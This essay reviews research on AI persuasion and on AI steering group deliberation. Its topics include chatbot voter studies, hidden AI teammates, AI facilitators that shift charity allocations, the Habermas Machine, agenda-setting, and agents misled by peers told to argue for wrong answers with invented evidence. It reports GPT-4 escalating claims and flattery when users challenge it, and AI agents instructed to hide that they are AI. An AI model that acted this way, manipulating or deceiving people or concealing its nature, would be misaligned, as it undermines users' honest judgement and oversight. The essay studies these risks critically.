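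The last row suggests that falsehood isn't what makes a model persuasive, since an instruction to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of solid ones and adds weaker ones. If so, any pressure to win arguments by volume will tend to produce falsehoods. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift views by 15.9 pp and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

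A persuasive model needn't be expensive. Choosing among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. One department could therefore argue skillfully for its plan using software that runs on a laptop and lacks the safeguards that large AI companies build into their products.

A companion study in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in three countries. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that the chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Chatbots told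 to avoid facts were much less persuasive.

Chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, which Rand attributed to inaccuracies in right-leaning material online. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025). So giving both sides of a committee the same AI and the same instruction to be honest doesn't guarantee that the AI's arguments for each side will be equally accurate. If the members can't detect the inaccuracies, they won't hold them against the side that benefits.

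### Listeners who don't argue back

Some of an AI's influence may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote every reply, instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

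The experimenters changed only the label on the speaker, so this comes close to a test that holds the substance of the arguments fixed. The control is imperfect because the model responds to what participants write, so someone who argues less will get different replies.

Tomaino proposes that arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. People enjoy changing someone's mind, so they argue with a person, but they tend to think of an AI's position as fixed in its programming, so they don't bother arguing with it. Three further results support this. The AI label made less difference when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or told them to try to persuade their partner. It had no advantage over the human label when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

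Other findings suggest that the effect has limits. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study of 482 American adults in which a chatbot challenged people's reasoning about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Their confidence in their choice did not fall significantly. This doesn't clearly contradict Tomaino, because participants rated their confidence after a single response from the AI, without arguing with it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The label may matter less when the conversation is about evidence than when it is about taste.

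The effect can explain at most part of the AI's lead over the debaters, since nobody told those participants what they were talking to. Some probably guessed. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the full-speed version. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may in any case give people less chance to think of objections.

If committee members are less inclined to argue with an AI than with a person, one member's reluctance could also affect the others. A nurse who would challenge the senior surgeon's figure for waiting times may say nothing when the committee's AI assistant gives the same figure. Her colleagues may then take her silence for agreement.

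### A model that argues harder when challenged

One drawback of arguing back is that it can prompt the AI to write more. Katherine Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users — and how to fight back* that 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the replies.

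When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, adds that users hadn't asked for much of the extra data, which could overwhelm them into overriding their own expert judgment.

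Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may behave differently, and some may instead give way too easily. The second objection matters more, because answering doubts with more evidence is useful when a recommendation is sound but harmful when it is wrong. Walsh reports that GPT-4 also defended wrong suggestions, but without an agreed right answer it is hard to say how often the consultants' challenges should have succeeded.

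Still, questioning the AI in this study led it to make more claims, and the evidence on claim density shows that more claims are what persuade people. Yet questioning the answer is the usual advice to someone who doubts it. Arguing back may make people more resistant, as Tomaino found, but it also gives them more claims to resist. The researchers recommend checking the answer outside the chat. A committee member who doubts the assistant's figure for nursing costs would do better to phone the finance office than to ask the assistant whether it is sure.

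### From a private chat to a vote

The effects on opinion fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the same policy proposals again, and 2,782 did so, most of them about ten months after the experiment and the rest after at least five. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

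The fading of this persuasive effect is reassuring when a voter talks to a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn, but it doesn't help a hospital committee that hears the case for a plan at two o'clock and votes at four. The members vote while the effect is near its peak, and the hospital has signed the contract by the time their opinions drift back. A short adjournment may not help much either, because 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 study.

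An invented example shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose nine committee members each vote for a plan if their support is above 50 on the 100-point scale. Their support is drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, so the plan starts out slightly unpopular. Now suppose a persuader talks to each member separately and shifts their support by the average amount from the experiments.

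| Who argued for the plan, and when the committee votes | Mean support | Chance that the plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.0 | 27% |
| Elite debater, same day | 53.3 | 66% |
| AI, same day | 57.9 | 83% |
| AI, ten months earlier | 46.9 | 35% |

A lead of 4.6 percentage points over the debater adds 17 points to the plan's chance of winning, because many members' views are close to 50. If most members had firm views far from 50, the same shift would change few votes.

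The calculation assumes that the results of private chats between strangers carry over to colleagues who are about to decide together, but persuasion could be weaker or stronger in a group. Members know and trust one another, which may protect them against a persuasive outsider. They also talk before voting, so one member may spot a false claim that the others missed, or repeat one to members who would otherwise never have heard it. The experiments tested one listener at a time, so settling this would require experiments with whole groups.

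Simon doubts that persuasive AI will influence the public as much as some people fear, because the difficult part is getting people's attention. Most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing transport policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. This is a good argument about elections, but it applies much less to a committee, whose members have already agreed to turn up, read the papers and listen to the case.

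## How an AI can steer a group from inside

An AI inside a committee's discussion has more ways to affect the outcome than a persuader who talks to members one at a time and has to change each mind separately. Some of these ways require no argument.

| Channel | What goes in | What the AI controls | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing as a participant | The papers and messages that every member sees | What it says, how often, and how readily it gives way | Messages that the others can adopt, answer or ignore |
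| Choosing what to summarise | Everything the members have said | Which points it repeats, and in what words | A shorter record, which members then discuss instead of the original |
| Drafting the text | Members' opinions and comments | The wording, and which of many possible drafts anyone sees | A text to rank, amend or adopt |
| Setting order and timing | The options, the clock and the discussion so far | Which question comes next, and when to call for a decision | A sequence of questions that ends in a decision |

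A facilitator often uses the last three channels at once, and these channels are harder to notice than the first. Members can dispute a claim because they know somebody made it, but few people dispute an agenda.

### One more voice at the table

Group members can discount what an AI says if they know which member it is, but online they may not know. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-member text chats to work on a survival exercise, a self-driving car dilemma or a film plot. Some teammates were AI agents with ordinary first names and instructions never to reveal what they were. After ten minutes, participants labelled 32% of the AI agents as AI, but also 28% of the humans. A statistical model using measurements of the same messages identified the AI in 95% of the groups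 with two humans and one AI. Participants relied on the wrong cues, such as quick replies and fluent prose.

Yan and colleagues made some AI agents supportive and others contrarian. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57, about the same as for human teammates (5.47), and their trust in contrarian agents at 4.87. The experiment shows that a hidden AI can be trusted about as much as a human member, and it suggests that an AI loses trust by raising objections. The researchers didn't measure what the groups decided, so the experiment doesn't show whether that trust lets an AI change a decision.

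Whoever configures such an agent can set how much it talks. These agents checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted after half of those checks, so each sent about 12 messages in ten minutes, roughly as many as the average group member. If the researchers had told the agents to post 90% of the time, each would have sent nearly twice as many. In human groups, talking more tends to raise a person's standing, and a software agent needs no confidence or status to talk more.

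Several AI participants can act as a bloc without coordinating. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents repeatedly describe the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners until the group settled on a shared description. When one player in eight was an AI, groups agreed 8% more closely than all-human groups. When a third were AIs, agreement fell by 23%, yet the AIs supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When three quarters were AIs, agreement recovered, but the groups adopted the AIs' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares where people had tended to see something like a sitting rabbit.

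The agents all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. Telling the agents to hold on to their own wording more firmly increased their influence over the ideas in the final description but left the group in less agreement. The game differs greatly from a hospital committee choosing a plan, because nobody gave reasons and there was no correct description. But it shows that a group can drift towards an AI's framing without any persuasion. If several committee members consult the same chatbot before a meeting, they may bring the same framing into the room and mistake the overlap for independent agreement.

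### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

People can go along with a group without believing it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) at the Russian bank Sberbank tested whether people also do this with an AI. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who on 12 of the dilemmas all gave an answer most people would reject. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a sentence or two of philosophical justification. Each participant answered aloud and then privately on a form.

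When the majority was six human actors, 56% of people's spoken answers differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6% when an AI gave reasons for its answers. By the researchers' conformity score, this AI influenced people about as much as the actors did, while an AI that gave no reasons influenced them less. The researchers conclude that people agreed with the actors only outwardly but adopted the AI's view as their own.

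The gap between spoken and written answers can't establish this by itself. Someone who ignores the AI will also give the same answer aloud and in writing, and the gap was smallest, at 0.8%, for the AI that gave no reasons. The conclusion therefore depends on the conformity score, which the paper describes inconsistently. The reference answers supposedly came from people under no pressure, yet answers close to them count as conforming. Interviews give the conclusion some support. One participant said that the AI had made the issue clearer and that the decision was still entirely their own.

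Each condition had only about 41 people, and the "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. If the finding holds up, though, a secret ballot would not be enough to protect a committee's vote, because it lets members vote against a majority they only pretended to agree with but doesn't change views they have adopted.

An AI system can also supply the majority in a group by having one agent agree with another. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one AI agent argued for a position, and a second was either persuaded or not. In some cases, the second agent had a friendly chat with the human participant first. When the second agent was persuaded, the participant saw someone else accept the position but received no new evidence for it.

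### What a summary repeats

The fullest evidence on facilitators comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind. In two studies, 879 online participants (a few of whom took part twice) worked in groups of three to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately wrote down how they would split money among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then wrote down a split again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

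The first study compared three AI models as facilitators and gave them minimal instructions. In the second, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two rounds facilitated by versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion. The other looked for common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and stepped in when it found one. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

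Neither version of the facilitator helped groups agree significantly more than they did without one. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. More than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

But the facilitators seem to have changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would receive in an equal split. If the problem-spotter had run every round of the second study, the charity would have received roughly $115 less out of $6,281.

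The steering result is exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned to test individual charities and chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Both results for the Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter threshold of 0.1%. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of even one passing that threshold by luck would be less than 2%.

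That calculation may be too generous. If the test counted group members separately, the threshold means less, because three people who have just agreed on a split provide little more information than one. Each estimate also rests on only about 75 groups, and a charity's share depended partly on which two others it was competing with. For a repeat to be convincing, researchers would have to name the charity and the direction of the shift in advance.

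The researchers' explanation, based on reading the transcripts, is that facilitators kept restating the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones, which turned a passing suggestion into a number for everyone to react to. In one discussion from the first study, a participant wanted to give 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had given it nothing but was happy to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and the first participant offered to drop the charity too. Gemini then asked the group to confirm that split and announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after its opening greeting. It had asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans, so the group might have reached the same decision without Gemini.

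Restating unusual proposals could explain why shares moved, but it would explain why the same charity lost money under both facilitators only if the unusual proposals for that charity were mostly low. The incentives may also have made restated numbers more influential. Members had five minutes and a reward for agreeing, so they had good reason to settle on whatever number was in front of them. Many real committees are under similar pressure at the end of a long meeting.

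Members had the same information about the charities with or without a facilitator, so this comparison comes close to holding substance fixed. If the shift is real, it is a clear case of steering. No one can say whether it made the decisions worse, because there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and clean oceans.

### Feeling included

Participants preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and about 200 of their comments explaining why mentioned inclusion, such as the facilitator making sure everyone was heard. But members did not share the turns more equally than they did without a facilitator. The problem-spotter invited quiet members to speak roughly once per discussion, about 250 times in total, with no measurable effect on the balance. Groups also wrote slightly fewer messages themselves, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

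Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. Ratings taken right after each round showed no benefit from the AI, and participants felt as heard without one (4.5 out of 5) as with one (4.4). The sense of inclusion appeared only when people looked back and explained which round they had liked best. The label may still be a little harsh, because a member whose point appears in the summary has been acknowledged in a way that message counts don't capture.

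Participants also preferred facilitators that talked a lot. In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80% of the words in their discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 65%, and participants liked it least. A hospital that chose meeting software by user ratings might therefore get the software that left its staff the least room to speak.

### Summaries in a group that already leans one way

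Even an accurate summary can push a group further toward one side if most of its members already favor that side. People who discuss an issue with others who share their view often become more extreme, partly because they hear many more arguments for that view than against it. A summary of such a discussion repeats the imbalance.

In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of AI in text chats about Dutch climate policies. The discussion paused every two and a half minutes for a message from the AI. The supportive version summarised common ground and suggested a compromise. The deliberative version compared the discussion with a national survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a viewpoint that nobody in the chat had expressed, and presented evidence for it.

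With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further, on average, in the direction they already leaned, while most groups became more moderate with the deliberative AI. Participants also said the deliberative AI brought in more new arguments and made it easier to disagree with the dominant view.

This pilot study had 16 students, who each tried both versions. The researchers describe their findings as descriptive and didn't test the changes in polarisation for statistical significance. The idea behind the study is still plausible, and it complicates the notion of a neutral facilitator. An AI that repeats only what members have said preserves or strengthens the group's existing lean, but if it adds a missing viewpoint, it has to choose which of many to add. Moderation also isn't always an improvement, since a group that leans strongly towards a good plan may be right.

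### The power to write the draft

Whoever drafts a proposal has power over the outcome even if the group can vote the proposal down. Suppose a hospital has no budget for extra nurses, and the middle member of the committee would like to hire 10. If the drafter can put a single proposal to a yes-or-no vote, a proposal to hire 19 can pass, because the middle member prefers 19 to zero, which is slightly further from 10. Everyone who wanted more than 10 will vote for it too. The committee then hires almost twice as many nurses as its middle member wanted, even though no one has said anything misleading. The drafter loses most of this power if members can amend the text or choose between several drafts.

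The Habermas Machine, the best-known AI drafter, gives members that choice. Named after the philosopher, this Google DeepMind system writes statements for groups who disagree about politics. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
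2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, under a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. Members rank the resulting statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
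6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. Members rank those too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Members never talk to one another, so everything they learn about the group's views comes through the drafter. In a comparison with 75 human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

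The process changed what people thought as well as what they signed. Groups became less divided, with the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue widening by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge, so a joint statement apparently influences people in a way that raw opinions don't. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so whoever writes the draft may have this influence, whether human or AI.

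The Habermas Machine's second model selects drafts for predicted approval, which depends on wording as well as content. Researchers also made a small, cheap model much more persuasive in one-to-one conversations by choosing among drafts according to their predicted effect on the reader. The machine uses this technique to find a text that members will accept, and it has no means of checking facts. The resulting statement will probably be well written, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may be ill-informed if the group's opinions are.

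### Majorities, minorities and bias

An AI drafting statements to win approval could write only what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale between the two sides of each issue. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, so letting members object to the draft seems to have given the minority more than its proportional share of the text.

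Although the wording moved toward the minority, members' opinions more often moved toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This could be harmless, since a majority may have the better arguments, but a statement that treats the minority generously might also make its members more willing to give up their position. The numerical scale is also fairly rough. The position it gave a person's written opinion explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly that person said they agreed or disagreed.

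The machine might also favour one side of an issue whatever the group thinks. This concern is strongest for a virtual citizens' assembly that the researchers ran in 2023, in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, discussed nine questions. On five of them, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, enough to change the result of a vote.

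The researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned further towards one side also moved further towards it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI didn't cause the shifts. The result doesn't establish this, because the estimate was positive but imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. The test also measured only which side a statement was on, so it would miss a statement that took a middle position but put one side's case in more attractive words. The assembly had no comparison groups that discussed the same questions without the AI, which would be the most direct way to measure how much of the shift it caused.

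### Is agreement the right target?

Later critics have focused on the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of their arguments. Volpe (2025) objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views in discussion, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choice of what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine rankings already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart warn that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political disagreements.

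*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay led by Tessler, partly answers Volpe. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't personally believe it. A good statement could therefore set out exactly where a group disagrees and leave the rest to a vote or a negotiation. That is a sensible use of a drafter, but the system still selects statements by how much members will like them, so a statement that describes a disagreement clearly may well lose to one that blurs it.

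*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in systems like the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Such representatives would let many more people take part, but they could also remove the step that helped minorities most, unless people read what their representatives have agreed to and object when it is wrong.

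### Order and timing

The order in which a group considers its options can decide the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three members of the hospital committee rank three plans like this.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | More staff | More beds | New software |
| Surgeon | More beds | New software | More staff |
| Finance director | New software | More staff | More beds |

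In a vote between two plans, staff beats beds, beds beats software, and software beats staff, each time by two votes to one. If the committee votes on two plans first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so an AI that sets the agenda could pick the winner by choosing which plan comes last. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They require an unusual pattern of preferences, and members who foresee the outcome can vote tactically, so real committees are less exposed to this kind of manipulation than the one in this example.

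Order and timing had more ordinary effects in the charity discussions. In one, GPT-5 mini opened by offering three ready-made splits, with labels such as "urgent need", before anyone had given an opinion. One participant just picked one of them. The model then averaged the members' proposals, presented the average to the group, and asked for small changes so that everyone could converge quickly. This made it harder for the group to move away from the model's first numbers.

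The model also entered 40% for a rainforest charity when one participant had twice asked for 20%. As a result, its last proposal gave that charity 21% instead of 14%, and took the difference from humanitarian aid for Sudan. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could object. A group under time pressure has little chance of catching a mistake in the final summary. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. But the 7-point error was larger than the 5.5-point shift in the main result, even though the facilitator had no stake in the outcome.

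### When a facilitator helps

The charity task gave facilitators little to contribute, because every member had the same information. They should be more useful when members know different things and don't share what they know, as in the hidden-profile experiments with human groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 three-person groups had to choose the best job candidate using information divided among the members. An AI facilitator raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

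This is a large gain, and the task, unlike the charity study's, had a correct answer. The researchers designed the facilitator to target three known obstacles to sharing information. They think this may explain the improvement, but they can't confirm it from their data. Participants also preferred facilitation addressed to the whole group over facilitation addressed to individuals.

Parisi and colleagues cite *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a large preregistered experiment with the same type of puzzle, as evidence that AI facilitation may not reliably improve a group's performance. Its result may differ from the earlier, more encouraging one because the facilitators did different things. A facilitator that asks each member what they know about a candidate's weaknesses is more likely to bring out a hidden fact than one that recaps what everyone has already heard.

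The successful facilitator saw neither the candidates' ratings nor the right answer. The researchers point out that groups could therefore use such a facilitator without giving it confidential information. This restriction should also limit steering, because the facilitator can't use ratings it hasn't seen to pick its own favourite. It can still, however, repeat one member's favourite more often than another's.

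## When the listeners are AI models

An argument can now determine a decision without any human reading it. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI assistant which of five plans would do most to shorten waits in the emergency department. The assistant consults five other agents, some of them run by vendors, and reports a single recommendation. If it picks a weak plan because one agent wrote the longest case for it, the manager has no way to notice. Companies already build systems in which one agent directs others. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a study of how lead agents use their subordinates' material, cites two examples from Anthropic, a research system and a tool for running teams of coding agents.

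### One deciding agent and five peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement on questions with known answers. Five peer agents each chose an answer and gave a reason. The researchers told some of these agents to argue for a particular wrong option as persuasively as they could, inventing evidence if necessary. A deciding agent then read the question and the five responses, in random order, and gave the final answer.

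Some questions came from difficult exams, some asked which software tool to use, and others used short passages to test for social bias. Some of these passages contain the answer, and for the rest the right response is "unknown". The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on passages about race and ethnicity.

| Wrong peers out of five | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer "unknown" | o4-mini, answer "unknown" |
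|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% | 24% | 28% |

One or two wrong peers did almost no harm, but accuracy fell once wrong peers formed a majority. The same happened on science and engineering exam questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% with five honest peers to 20% with five dishonest ones. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, fell from 38% to less than 1%.

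Most of the models in the study were old by 2026. The researchers included o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering, to check whether reasoning helps. Reasoning helped when the passage contained the answer, but o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the question was open and three peers were wrong.

The instructions probably explain part of the collapse. The researchers told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to combine everyone's views into one conclusion, so an agent that reported the majority view was partly following instructions. An agent that only counted votes, including its own, would be right about half the time with three wrong peers, who would tie with the agent and the two honest peers, and almost never with four, who would outvote the rest. The real agents did better than this, so they gave the question some weight,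 but the votes shouldn't matter when a passage contains the answer.

In one passage, a man throws a bottle at a bartender who has refused to serve him, and the question is who started the fight. Three of the five peers argued that nobody could tell. The deciding agent, which the researchers had asked to explain itself in this case, agreed with them and cited the majority.

### Ability, length and style

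The researchers also varied which model wrote the wrong answers, without telling the deciding agent. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 30% of exam questions right when three peers running on the same model gave wrong answers, and 23% when those peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Only the text could have revealed which model the peers ran on, so the more capable model presumably wrote more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are especially persuasive to others from the same family. Their evidence is mixed, because Qwen2.5 14B misled the 7B model more than GPT-4o did on exam questions but less on the bias passages.

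To test the effect of length, the researchers lengthened a single wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the four honest peers still wrote one sentence each.

| Questions | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race passages, answer in passage | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Race passages, answer "unknown" | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
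| Exam questions | 38.8% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Choosing a tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The ten-point drop for the 14B model resembles the effect of speaking time in human groups. One peer, outnumbered four to one, won more decisions by writing about 250 words instead of 60. But accuracy on exam questions hardly changed, and the researchers tested length only on these two Qwen models. The evidence that length matters is therefore weaker than the evidence that a wrong majority does.

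The drop may have been largest on passages that contain the answer because a peer with the wrong answer can argue that the evidence is insufficient. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may tend to favor such cautious arguments. In one published example, the 14B model chose a five-sentence argument of this kind over several correct one-sentence answers and repeated its wording.

Ko and colleagues told three peers with wrong answers to stress their own credibility, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the peers more persuasive to the 7B model, and some made them slightly less so. The 14B model made more mistakes on exam questions when peers stressed their credibility or argued from logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to seven percentage points on bias questions when the passage left the answer open, but had no effect when the passage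 contained the answer. The style instructions changed the arguments' length by only about five words. However, the instruction to use logic also asked for data and references, so it may have changed the claims as well as their presentation.

### Asch's experiments

The collapse under a wrong majority resembles a famous result about people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one worked for the experimenter, and these accomplices gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. Without group pressure, people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland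 and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects a franc for each correct answer.

Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but increasing the majority to as many as 15 added little. A single truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Even a partner whose answer was more obviously wrong than the majority's reduced them to 9%.

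Allies helped Ko's deciding agents much less than they helped Asch's subjects. The agents still had two honest peers when their accuracy began to collapse, and GPT-4o still had one when its accuracy fell to 47%. Asch's subjects seem to have given in mainly when everyone else was against them, while the models followed the balance of votes.

Whether people conform also depends on who the majority is. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and 8% when it didn't. This is one reason to consider hiding models' identities from one another.

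### Why models may conform for different reasons

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines informational conformity as going along because one assumes the others are probably right, and normative conformity as going along to be accepted or to avoid social penalties. Asch found both in his interviews. Some subjects decided they must be wrong, while others gave in to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves.

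A deciding agent has no colleagues to embarrass it, so its errors more likely come from its training. In the text that models learn from, common answers and detailed explanations are probably right more often than others, so a model may treat agreement and length as evidence. Developers then tune models using people's ratings, which may further reward answers that are agreeable and look thorough. Ko and colleagues didn't test these explanations. If the explanations are right, the deciding agent errs by trusting usually reliable clues in a setting where someone is faking them.

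In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) examined the internal activity of four models as they gave in to unanimous peers, and could still detect the premise behind each model's original answer. This doesn't prove that the models secretly disagreed, because they also represented the premise behind their peers' answer. Ni also found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when Ni hid that answer. Ko's deciding agents never answered before reading their peers' responses, so Ko may have tested them when they were most likely to give in.

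*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, for example describing the destruction of a rainforest as "relentless". The model then read that other participants had all picked the less preferred of two possible words, and chose from those two words and two fillers.

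With ten such participants, the models chose the less-favoured word 49 percentage points more often if it was one they sometimes gave unprompted. The increase was 30 points for a near-synonym they had never given, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The participants gave no reasons, so their agreement alone produced these shifts. The effect levelled off at about five participants. For words the models sometimes gave unprompted, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

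Switching between near-synonyms doesn't make an answer worse, so this doesn't show that newer models would abandon a correct answer. It is reassuring that the models rejected far-fetched words, but these results suggest that agreement has the most influence when the options are close, and the plans on a hospital's shortlist are all plausible.

### Panels that drift towards the middle

A group of models that discuss a question can reach a worse answer than its best-informed member would alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four models on several tasks, including ranking 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. One member of each team received expert information from NASA. The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert member's own ranking, and 82% more when the researchers told everyone who the expert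 was. According to earlier research cited in the paper, human teams perform as well as their expert once they know who it is.

The other members treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and looked for a middle position. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another member called the point valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams of eight fell further behind their expert than smaller teams did.

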